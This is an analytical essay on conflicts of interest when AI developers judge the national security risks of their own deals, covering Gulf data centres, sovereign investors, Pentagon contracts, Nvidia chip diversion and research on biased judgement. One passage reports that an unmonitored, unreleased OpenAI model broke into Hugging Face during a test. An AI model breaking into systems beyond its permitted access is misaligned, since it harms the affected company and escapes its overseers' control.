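# Conflicts of interest when AI companies judge the national security risks of their own deals

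## The deals, their risks and who judges them

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Training and running these models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and many billions of dollars. In recent years, developers have sought these resources in the Gulf states and from sovereign wealth funds, and have found customers in foreign ministries and at the Pentagon. These deals are contracts and investments that bring a developer money, computing power or access to a market. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, such as a state fund, a data centre partner or a defence ministry.

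Some of these deals could harm the national security of the United States or its allies. A foreign partner might pass chips on to China, or a spy might copy a model from a building that the developer does not own. Government agencies review some of these risks, but much of what the public hears about how large they are comes from the developers, who profit if the deal goes ahead. How credible their claims are depends partly on who else examines the deal and what the developer has put in writing.

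### Four kinds of deal

The largest deals are for computing centres abroad. Stargate UAE, which became public during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, is a planned ten-square-mile campus. The Emirati firm G42 is funding and building it, and OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies expect to run their systems there. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for the Georgetown research centre CSET, put the first phase at one gigawatt of power and around 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Under a preliminary agreement between the American and Emirati governments, up to 500,000 such chips might go to the Emirates each year, a fifth of them for G42's own systems and the rest for American firms operating there.

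One risk at a site like this is diversion, in which someone ships chips, or rents out time on them, to a buyer whom US rules exclude. G42's past ties to Huawei and other Chinese firms made this a particular worry. Someone could also steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them has the model without the monitoring and filters that the developer runs around it. The campus itself could also be attacked. A site of that size is impossible to hide, and an enemy with missiles or drones could destroy, within hours, computing power on which American companies had come to rely.

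Developers also sell foreign governments access to models. In February 2025 OpenAI agreed with Estonia to bring a version of ChatGPT into the country's secondary schools. Few people would see that deal as a security threat, but a similar contract with an interior ministry or an intelligence service is riskier because the customer may use the model for surveillance, hacking or weapons work. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can at least look for misuse, but some government customers want the model on their own closed networks, where the developer can see little or nothing of how it is used.

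Foreign state funds buy shares in the developers. The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, joined the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic closed in September 2025. The risk is that such investors gain leverage over the developer. A shareholder with a board seat can steer decisions or see technical secrets, and one without a seat can still decline to join the next round. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars more will be aware of this even if no investor mentions it.

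The last group is military contracts. In June 2025 the US Department of Defense gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototype AI tools, and in July it made similar awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Misuse by the customer is a risk here too, even though the customer is the developer's own government. Officers may trust a model with a task it cannot do reliably, or use it for a purpose the developer's terms forbid. Model weights stored on military networks are also an attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

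### Who can stop a deal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on export licences, which give permission to send controlled goods or technology to a foreign person or country. Advanced AI chips bound for the Gulf need one. BIS can refuse a licence, approve it, or approve it with conditions, which provide most of the security. In September 2024 the government cleared advanced chips for a facility that Microsoft operates within G42's data centres, with limits on access and use. For the much larger exports under discussion in 2025, Chavez expected licences to ban Chinese-origin technology and personnel and to require logs, audits and an American right to inspect. In October 2025 the government had still not authorised the chips for Stargate UAE, and the two sides had not settled the detailed security terms.

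Export controls have traditionally covered things that cross a border, and AI models don't fit that description well. A January 2025 rule would have extended export licensing to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Using export powers can also bring the government into conflict with a developer, as it did with an order in June 2026.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases that bring control of an American business. Since a 2018 law, it can also review smaller stakes in companies that hold critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the stake brings a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. The committee can require a mitigation agreement, which sets conditions for the deal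 to go ahead, and it can ask the President to block or unwind the purchase. A fund that takes a small stake with none of those rights generally falls outside the committee's authority. Such a passive investor can still have informal leverage over a company if it supplies billions that the company would struggle to do without.

The Pentagon's power comes from being a buyer. It chooses its contractors, writes security requirements into their contracts and can cancel those contracts. For classified work it also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence over the contractor, so a Gulf stake in a developer might matter there even where CFIUS had no say. Because the Pentagon is itself the customer, it is a poor judge of whether the customer might misuse what it buys.

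None of these powers neatly covers selling model access to a friendly foreign government. None of the three bodies is specifically responsible for judging whether a data centre could survive a missile strike, though BIS could weigh that danger when it considers a licence.

Official reviewers also have their own interests. Chavez noted that US officials were promoting Stargate UAE as a strategic win over China while its safeguards were still under negotiation. In August 2025 Trump announced that NVIDIA and AMD would get licences to sell certain AI chips to China if they paid the government 15% of the revenue. That share gives the government a reason to approve sales regardless of what its analysts think. CSET warned that such "pay-to-export" arrangements weaken American leverage and make transfers of advanced technology routine, with little oversight.

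The companies do some of the oversight themselves. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 came with a binding security agreement that the US and UAE governments helped negotiate. It commits both firms to export law and to safeguards against diversion, enforceable through financial penalties and arbitration in London. But a joint committee of Microsoft and G42, meant to meet every quarter, checks compliance, and the text of the agreement has not been published. In October 2025, Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement and came only under a broad partnership between the two governments.

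### What developers publish about risk

Five types of document carry a developer's own account of risk.

| Document | When it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Standing policy, with periodic revisions | Which model capabilities would be dangerous, and what the company will do when a model reaches them |
| System card | Usually with a new model | Test results and safeguards for that model |
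| Risk report | At Anthropic, every three to six months | The overall risk from the company's models, and whether the benefits justify it |
| Policy paper | Whenever the company chooses | The company's case for a law, a rule or a government decision |
| Securities filing | At a stock market listing and regularly afterwards | Anything that could materially hurt investors |

Securities filings are new for companies that only develop AI. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first such company to list its shares, and it raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so its wording carries more weight than a blog post's. But filings describe harm to shareholders. Diverted chips would matter there as a possible fine or lost licence, and a company might not have to warn about a deal that was bad for the country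 but good for its share price.

AI developers use their safety frameworks to explain how they judge risk in general. All three leading companies build these frameworks around models rather than deals.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the closest to an exception. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page last updated on 2 December. It sets thresholds for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, models that could help a well-resourced team design new ones, untrustworthy models in sensitive positions, and models that automate research. It also requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, to review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships) for consistency with this policy". Because the policy is about models, the officer might well object to a hosting contract that left weights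 less secure than Anthropic had promised, but the policy does not address whether a Gulf fund should own part of the company. It also does not require Anthropic to publish the officer's findings.

The same policy governs the risk reports. It defines their scope as the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions", which is broad enough to include a data centre contract. The required contents are narrower: threat models, evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and a judgement of whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, begins its analysis with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, and sets out its argument in eight numbered claims. The redaction rules may also keep readers from learning about counterparties. Anthropic allows itself to redact material to meet contractual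 obligations to third parties, and gives the names of organisations it works with as an example of what it may protect. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists.

An older plan went further in vetting partners. In October 2024 Anthropic described a process of "enhanced due diligence", which it called non-binding, for customers who needed the standard safeguards adjusted, for example for safety testing. It planned to judge potential partners on their overall trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was, and it kept the plan on its policy page into the following years (Anthropic, 2026). This is a real check on counterparties, but it covers users of the model and would not apply to an investor or the owner of a data centre.

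Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets out five steps for a model: identifying risks, measuring capability, applying safeguards, assessing the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept it. No step calls for assessing the customer, the host country or the investor. One factor in the fourth step could even favour a sensitive deal. Google considers the "scope of the deployment" and observes that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones. That is sensible when the concern is that one of millions of users wants to build a weapon, but much less reassuring when the only customer is a foreign security service.

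OpenAI (2026) issued the *Frontier Governance Framework*, one of its two frameworks, on 28 May to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. The framework covers cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It focuses on severe harm, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. Like Google's framework, it does not assess counterparties or deals. The passage most relevant to Stargate UAE is a single line on weight security, which states that access controls and inspections protect the buildings that host the models. The line does not distinguish between a building in Texas and one owned by a company that a foreign state favours.

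The other document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), remains the foundation of the company's approach and concentrates on three areas of frontier capability. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Both reasons concerned models. The forthcoming Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. So a developer will sometimes publish embarrassing facts about its own models. Outside scrutiny of models has also grown. Four outside organisations evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, according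 to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026.

The frameworks cover some of the risks that deals create. They treat theft of weights seriously. Anthropic and Google both use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that grades security by how capable an attacker a developer's defences should withstand, and both recommend level 4 of 5 for models that could automate AI research. That standard would be as relevant to a data centre in Abu Dhabi as to one in Iowa. The frameworks only partly address misuse by customers. Google's threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons concerns actors with low to medium resources, not governments. At the research-automation threshold, Anthropic extends one recommendation to users backed by top-tier states, but it addresses this to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone. None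 of these documents has thresholds that cover chip diversion or investor leverage, the two risks that depend most on who the counterparty is.

The companies do vet their deals. Export law forbids sales to certain listed parties, so any exporter has to screen its customers, and a billion-dollar investment involves lawyers on both sides. But that work stays private. When a developer tells the public that a deal is safe, it usually does so in an announcement, an interview or a policy paper, where it doesn't have to meet any threshold set before it knew what the deal was worth.

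## What counts as a conflict of interest

The doctors, lawyers and philosophers who have worked on the idea use "conflict of interest" to describe a situation someone is in, whatever that person then does, whereas in everyday speech the term is an accusation. Their definition is easier to apply to a company because it doesn't require showing that the company lied.

### The definition

Much of the thinking about conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies often pay the people who judge their drugs. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, distinguished primary from secondary interests. The primary interest is whatever a professional's judgement ought to serve. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes Thompson's examples of a patient's welfare and the validity of research.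 The secondary interest is something else the professional wants, such as money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about the primary one.

In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on Thompson's work and made risk an explicit part of the definition. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, whether or not that influence occurs. The committee regarded most secondary interests as legitimate, and even desirable within limits.

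According to the philosopher Michael Davis, a person or company has a conflict of interest if another person depends on them to exercise judgement on that person's behalf, and they have a special interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. The main danger is that their judgement will be unreliable, even if they sincerely try to resist temptation.

A car dealer who praises a car has an interest but no conflict in this sense, because no sensible buyer relies on the dealer's judgement of it. Frontier developers are in a similar position when they lobby for a law, since most listeners know they are advocates. But when they publish risk reports that weigh benefits against dangers, or vouch for the security of a site that outsiders cannot enter, they are asking the public to rely on their judgement, and they can't then excuse themselves by saying that they are only businesses.

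Profit is a secondary interest when an AI company assesses the security risk of a deal, because the chance that chips at a foreign site will reach China does not depend on what the company owes its shareholders. Directors might object that their duties to shareholders make profit more than a secondary interest. That may be true when the board decides whether to sign the deal. The board may then face what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation, a separate term for two duties that each have a claim to come first. For example, a doctor may have to choose between keeping a patient's infection confidential and protecting someone the patient could infect.

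Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies list six questions for judging it, and a large data centre deal abroad rates as a severe conflict on most of them.

| Question | A developer judging its own data centre deal abroad |
|---|---|
| How valuable is the secondary interest? | Very: computing power worth billions of dollars |
| How long and close is the relationship? | Many years, and leaving is costly once models run at the site |
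| How much discretion does the judge have? | A lot, since the published safety frameworks set no thresholds for diversion or investor leverage |
| How important is the primary interest? | It is national security |
| How far would the harm spread? | Far: nobody can recall stolen model weights |
| How accountable is the judge? | Partly: the government licenses the chips, but the developer's own vetting stays private |

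### Bias, corruption, error and disagreement

An AI developer's security team has a conflict of interest as soon as it starts reviewing a deal its employer wants. If the team approves a foreign data centre, for example, it had a conflict whether or not a spy later copies a model's weights from the site.

Whether the team was biased is a separate question. Bias is an actual distortion of judgement, and it often has nothing to do with money. For example, engineers who designed a security system may think too highly of it. If a team member knew the site was unsafe and approved it in return for a bonus, that was corruption. The National Academies classify such cases under headings like misconduct and kickbacks, which call for different procedures. If the team used sound methods but missed something, that was honest error. An outsider who would have refused the site might have agreed with the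 team about every fact but wanted to take less risk for the same benefit, in which case more evidence about the site's security would not settle the disagreement.

These cases look much alike from the outside, so conflict of interest rules address circumstances rather than motives. The National Academies argue that outsiders usually can't establish motives reliably, that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow, and that the motives behind an institution's decisions are even harder to see than an individual's. They also argue against judging professionals by their decisions and ignoring their finances, because many of the people a decision affects can't judge it, and those who can may not be able to until the damage is done.

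### Individuals and institutions

An individual conflict of interest belongs to a person, and the obvious example is an employee who owns shares in the company. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. An employee who owned one ten-thousandth of the company would have held $96.5 million in shares, and a deal that raised the share price by 1% would have added almost $1 million to that. The employee could avoid the conflict by selling the shares or leaving the decision to a colleague.

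An institutional conflict is harder to remove than a personal one, because the organisation itself gains from the deal. Replacing the risk officer does not remove it, since even a successor who owns no shares would work for a company that needs the computing power and report to people who negotiated for it.

Nvidia, which designs the chips that most developers want, had both individual and institutional conflicts of interest in 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, until recently a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, and China denies that she was involved in espionage. Jensen Huang's relationship with a customer's executive was an individual conflict, and the board's response was an institutional one. *Jensen Huang should resign* (Hashim,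 2026) reported that the directors announced an investigation and, in the same statement, before anyone had investigated, said they had no reason to believe that national security had suffered. Nvidia's independent directors later hired an outside law firm to investigate.

### The argument against relying on developers

An assurance is a public statement that a risk is low or under control. The case for discounting a developer's assurances about its own deals goes like this:

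1. The developer gains from the deal.
2. Gain of this kind tends to distort judgement of the deal's risks.
3. Outsiders cannot check the judgement for themselves.
4. So the developer's assurance deserves little weight.
5. A judge separated from the commercial interest would do better.

It is usually easy to show that the developer gains, but harder to say how much. Psychologists have run experiments on whether the prospect of gain distorts the judgement of honest people.

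A developer's financial interest in a deal matters more when outsiders can't check its security claims. A mathematician's salary doesn't matter when judging a proof, because other mathematicians can check it. Similarly, a developer's financial interest would matter little if it published everything an expert needed to evaluate a site's security. But it has good reasons not to, since a full security plan would also help an attacker, and outsiders have to rely on its word for whatever it withholds.

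A listener can give a developer's assurance little weight without disbelieving it. If they thought a site was fairly risky before the developer spoke, they should still think so afterwards, but they shouldn't treat the assurance as evidence that the site is riskier.

The claim that an independent judge would be more credible doesn't follow from the rest of the argument. Someone with no stake in a deal may know much less about it and may have other interests. A developer's poor credibility doesn't show that anyone else is more credible, so the claim needs evidence from industries that have tried independent judgement.

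### "Everyone has interests"

Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and national correspondent for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, challenged this way of thinking in three articles in the journal in May 2015. In *Reconnecting the Dots*, Rosenbaum (2015) argued that some dealings between doctors and industry may compromise science but that others have brought many benefits, and that the subject should be discussed with less outrage and more rational assessment. In the series, she examined the emotions behind the rules but, according to *The New Republic*, made no specific proposal for handling conflicts.

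Robertson (2015), in *The Empire Strikes Back on Conflicts of Interest (COI) in Medicine*, called Rosenbaum's series an "artillery barrage" against the idea that conflicts are a problem at all. Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell, in *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, accused Rosenbaum of trying to rationalise financial conflicts. Robertson's description goes too far, since Rosenbaum accepted that some of these relationships can do harm.

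A stronger version of the objection is that everyone has interests, so pointing one out proves nothing. The first half is largely true. The US government's Office of Research Integrity says non-financial conflicts are found throughout academic research, where people want recognition and promotion. In AI, a think tank that warns about Gulf data centres may want attention or donations, a rival developer may want a deal to fail, and officials have interests too.

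Thompson has also warned against using the label too freely. Harvard's Ash Center reports an example from Thompson and a co-author, Fung, in which ethics rules kept an economist from working on federal student loan policy because she had student debt, as tens of millions of Americans do. Davis's word "special" helps limit the label, because a stake in one particular contract gives a listener reason to trust one speaker less than another, while an interest that nearly everyone shares does not.

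The National Academies say that rules single out money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition, not because it is necessarily more corrupting. A university can make a researcher sell shares but has no way to remove the researcher's desire to be right. Similarly, an AI developer could hand a risk judgement to someone who does not profit from the deal, but it could hardly find a competent judge with no opinions about AI.

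The label proves nothing about a single decision, but it is useful for studying many decisions together. According to a reply to Rosenbaum in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, industry bias in medical research becomes visible only when someone compares large numbers of studies, which requires researchers to disclose who paid them. Nobody has a comparable record for AI deals, because there have been few of them, the terms are mostly secret, and some harms would take years to surface. The objection therefore limits what critics can say about any one developer, but it does not give the public a reason to take the developer's word.

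### Warnings that profit the speaker

A company can also profit from warning about security risks. On 30 April 2025 Anthropic called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and claimed that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps. Nvidia dismissed such stories as "tall tales" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). The companies still disagreed in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, while Nvidia's Huang defended licensed sales (EconoTimes, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*).

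Anthropic has a commercial reason to want the chip controls, because it competes with Chinese developers who need the same chips. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, *The Intercept*'s Biddle (2026) raised another interest, Abu Dhabi's small ownership stake in the company. Anthropic did not mention the stake in a May 2026 policy paper in which it argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI.

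But Anthropic also had a reason to keep quiet. Nvidia is a major investor in the company (Semafor, *Anthropic*, 2026) and had pledged it $10 billion (Gülen, *Anthropic CEO slams US and Nvidia over AI chip sales to China*, 2026). In a January 2026 interview at Davos, Amodei still compared the sale of advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). A company that offends its own supplier and investor probably believes much of what it is saying, though it may also expect to gain more from the policy than it would lose by damaging the relationship.

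Anthropic was an advocate, like the car dealer, when it called for controls, but its factual claim that smuggling was going on was broadly right. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. His statement shows that a speaker can have a commercial interest in a warning and still be correct, though it doesn't confirm the baby bumps or settle whether a ban on all sales is wise.

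A developer can also have a conflict of interest when it warns about its own product, because saying that a model could help someone build a weapon also tells customers and investors how capable the model is. Huang has criticised such warnings more than once. In March he said, "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). He also pressed Amodei about his warnings at the White House, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). Huang has an interest in this argument too, since he sells chips to the whole industry and would lose if frightened voters slowed it down.

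Warning about danger can also hurt the company that does it. Fortune called the export controls that Anthropic faced in June 2026 an existential threat to the company, and officials who take a developer's warnings literally have more reason to impose such controls. The commercial effect of a warning is therefore much less clear than that of an assurance, which nearly always helps the deal. A vague warning about powerful AI does a developer little harm and may help sell the product, but a specific warning that leads the developer to delay a release or lose a contract is harder to explain as advertising.

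### A seller who says the sales are safe

Nvidia has a clear interest in selling chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He argues that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans push them to build their own. Anyone can test this policy argument against what is known about Chinese chipmakers. Huang's interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

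Huang also claimed with certainty for years that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Under questioning in the House on 1 December 2026, he mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). The public relied on Nvidia on such matters because it knew its customers far better than outsiders did, so Huang had a real conflict of interest.

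Jensen Huang's written assurances about Megaspeed also weakened within two days. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares his statements to the House and Senate. Huang told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He told the Senate only that he "did not believe" it was doing so, which could be true even if investigators prove that it was. He also dropped a sentence saying he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws, although he maintained at the hearing that it had. The Justice Department is criminally investigating possible violations involving Megaspeed, which denies the allegations.

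Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify the sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), and Representative Brian Mast spoke of "willful blindness". Nvidia says it did not know, and a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The letters may settle the matter, but a listener who had discounted Huang's assurances from the start because of what Nvidia stood to earn did not need to decide whether he was lying, willfully blind or mistaken.

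Outsiders also had some evidence to go on. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China, which is more than the planned first phase of Stargate UAE. China's customs records show 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that passes through Malaysia appears in only one set of figures. The category also includes servers that the US does not restrict. But machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had average values of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they were AI hardware. The firm behind the estimate, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip trade and so has an interest in striking findings, but readers can look up the customs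 figures themselves. Those figures don't show which customer diverted the chips, so the public still depended on Nvidia and the investigators for that.

### Turning a deal down

A company that refuses a profitable deal often still has a conflict of interest, because refusing can also benefit it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 gave it a "killer marketing advantage", in Biddle's view, because it came across as a company that puts values before profits. If customers and recruits reward that reputation, the company can recover what it gave up by refusing the deal.

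Nvidia also gave up some sales. In the 11 days between the announcement of Huang's resignation and his reinstatement, it said it had stopped shipping some chips to China, including the H200, a powerful chip that the US government had approved for sale there. By early December the company's market value had fallen more than $2 trillion from its October high, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and Congress was considering stricter controls. By then, regaining Washington's trust may have been worth more to Nvidia than the Chinese orders.

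A refusal is still better evidence of a company's real opinion of the risk than an assurance is, because the company gives up money it could have had. The evidence is weaker if the company gains something in return, such as publicity. A developer that quietly declines a contract therefore provides better evidence than one that declines in a press release, but the public seldom hears about quiet refusals.

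## How interest distorts honest judgement

A security team that sincerely tries to judge whether a foreign data centre is safe can still make errors that favour its company's financial interests. The main cause is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to support the conclusion one wants, often without noticing. A reviewer who hopes a site is safe may accept a reassuring inspection report at once but ask for a second opinion on a worrying one. Each step seems reasonable, so the reviewer ends up believing the result.

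When a developer's interest in a deal distorts its judgement, it mostly underrates the risk, so its errors add up over many deals. Random errors would cancel out, because the developer would overrate the risk about as often as it underrated it.

### Two sides of a motorcycle accident

The best-known experiments on this used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver who had hit him from behind. No witness had seen the collision, and the physical evidence was inconclusive. In 1993 the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues gave 160 students the same case file, assigned them at random to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side, and asked them to predict what a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs' predictions averaged $14,527 higher than the defendants', according to Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases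 in Client Representation*. The gap was almost half the actual award of $30,560.

In a later experiment, which Landeo (2014) describes in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, some students learned their role before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. The students who knew their role first showed more bias, and their pairs were less likely to settle. This suggests that the bias arises during reading. Reviewing their own experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) likewise attribute it to selective evaluation of information. An analyst at an AI company nearly always knows, before opening the file, which answer the company would like.

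The effect on settlements now looks weaker than it did. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their statistical analysis gave most of the credibility to there being no effect, though they still counted the replication as a success. The evidence that taking a side changes people's judgement is broader. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study in which first-year law students argued a randomly assigned side of a closely balanced case and, on average, came to believe that their side had the stronger case. In another experiment, offering €100 for an accurate prediction did not reduce the bias.

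Students were less biased after listing the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the motorcycle case to 98 MBA students and asked half of them to make such a list before negotiating. Without the list, the gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle. Telling people about the bias had no effect in earlier work, because they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

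An AI company might therefore benefit more from having its reviewers write down the case against a deal than from training them about bias. But Stark and Milyavsky report that when other researchers tried a similar exercise with practising lawyers on real cases, it did not help. Those researchers suspected that people resist more when they care more about the outcome. Employees reviewing a deal worth billions are probably more like the lawyers than the MBA students.

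### Auditors and the side they work for

Auditors are a closer comparison, since their job is to give an independent judgement of a company that pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor's auditors.

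The difference is modest, and chance alone would produce one as large in about one experiment in 27. The cases were also hypothetical. On the other hand, the only pressure on these auditors was a line in a questionnaire, whereas a real client can take its business elsewhere. The auditors' years of experience made no difference to their answers.

The second experiment tested whether people believe their own biased assessments. The researchers put 112 volunteers into groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a company, and an agent advising each. After giving their advice, the agents each wrote down a valuation that only the experimenters would see, and earned a bonus if it came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected them but greatly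 underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the hope of future business. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations, but with only 56 agents the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't rule out that the type of payment matters. It does show that people on a flat fee can take on their client's view. A risk officer who owns no shares in the AI company they work for may likewise take on the company's view.

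In real firms, the influence can also build up over years. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

### When advisers disclose the conflict

A common response to a conflict of interest is to make the adviser disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this remedy with jars of coins. One person guessed what a jar was worth and earned more for an accurate guess. Another gave advice and, in the version with a conflict, earned more if the guess was high. Disclosure failed because the people guessing did not discount the advice as much as they should have, and the advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed their interest.

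An adviser who expects their advice to be discounted has a reason to exaggerate it. This exaggeration is deliberate, unlike most of the bias in the auditing and lawsuit experiments. Disclosure can also make advisers feel they have given fair warning and are free to exaggerate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

Other researchers have found that disclosure helps, or that feedback, penalties and professional norms limit the harm. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the point is fair for AI companies, whose staff mostly believe what they write. When a developer admits that it would profit from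 a data centre, readers learn something useful, but the admission gives them no reason to think the rest of the document is more careful.

### Choosing the question and the test

A company's risk assessment involves many decisions before anyone reaches a conclusion, and any of them can bias the assessment even if every sentence in it is true. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say that frontier developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. The researchers belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest too, but developers' own practice supports their claim. The evidence comes mainly from tests of models, because companies keep the vetting of their deals private.

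An assessor must first decide which questions to ask. A developer could truthfully report that its chips abroad sit behind locked doors without ever asking whether the partner might rent out time on them to a Chinese company. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied which questions developers answer about bias, privacy, environmental costs and other effects on society. They gave scores from 0 to 3 for detail to 186 reports that developers published with their models and to 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The developers' reports averaged 0.77, and the outsiders' work averaged 2.64.

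That comparison is biased in favor of the outside evaluators, because the researchers found their papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects. The decline in what the same companies report over time is better evidence. Meta described its tests for bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest one. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply across developers after the third quarter of 2023, as companies that had once reported it stopped. In one of ten interviews with people at AI developers, an employee of a for-profit company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but an evaluation of chip diversion would rarely meet the first two conditions.

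Interest can also affect the choice of test. In 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Meta had tuned this version for conversation and that it differed substantially from the model it released. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This was closer to deliberately presenting the model in a good light than to self-deception.

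OpenAI's use of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is a less clear case. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and it became public only in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. OpenAI had agreed not to train the model on the problems, but only verbally. None of this shows that it broke the agreement, and the score may have been fair. But outsiders had to trust OpenAI on this, when the benchmark was supposed to let them assess the model without relying on the company's word.

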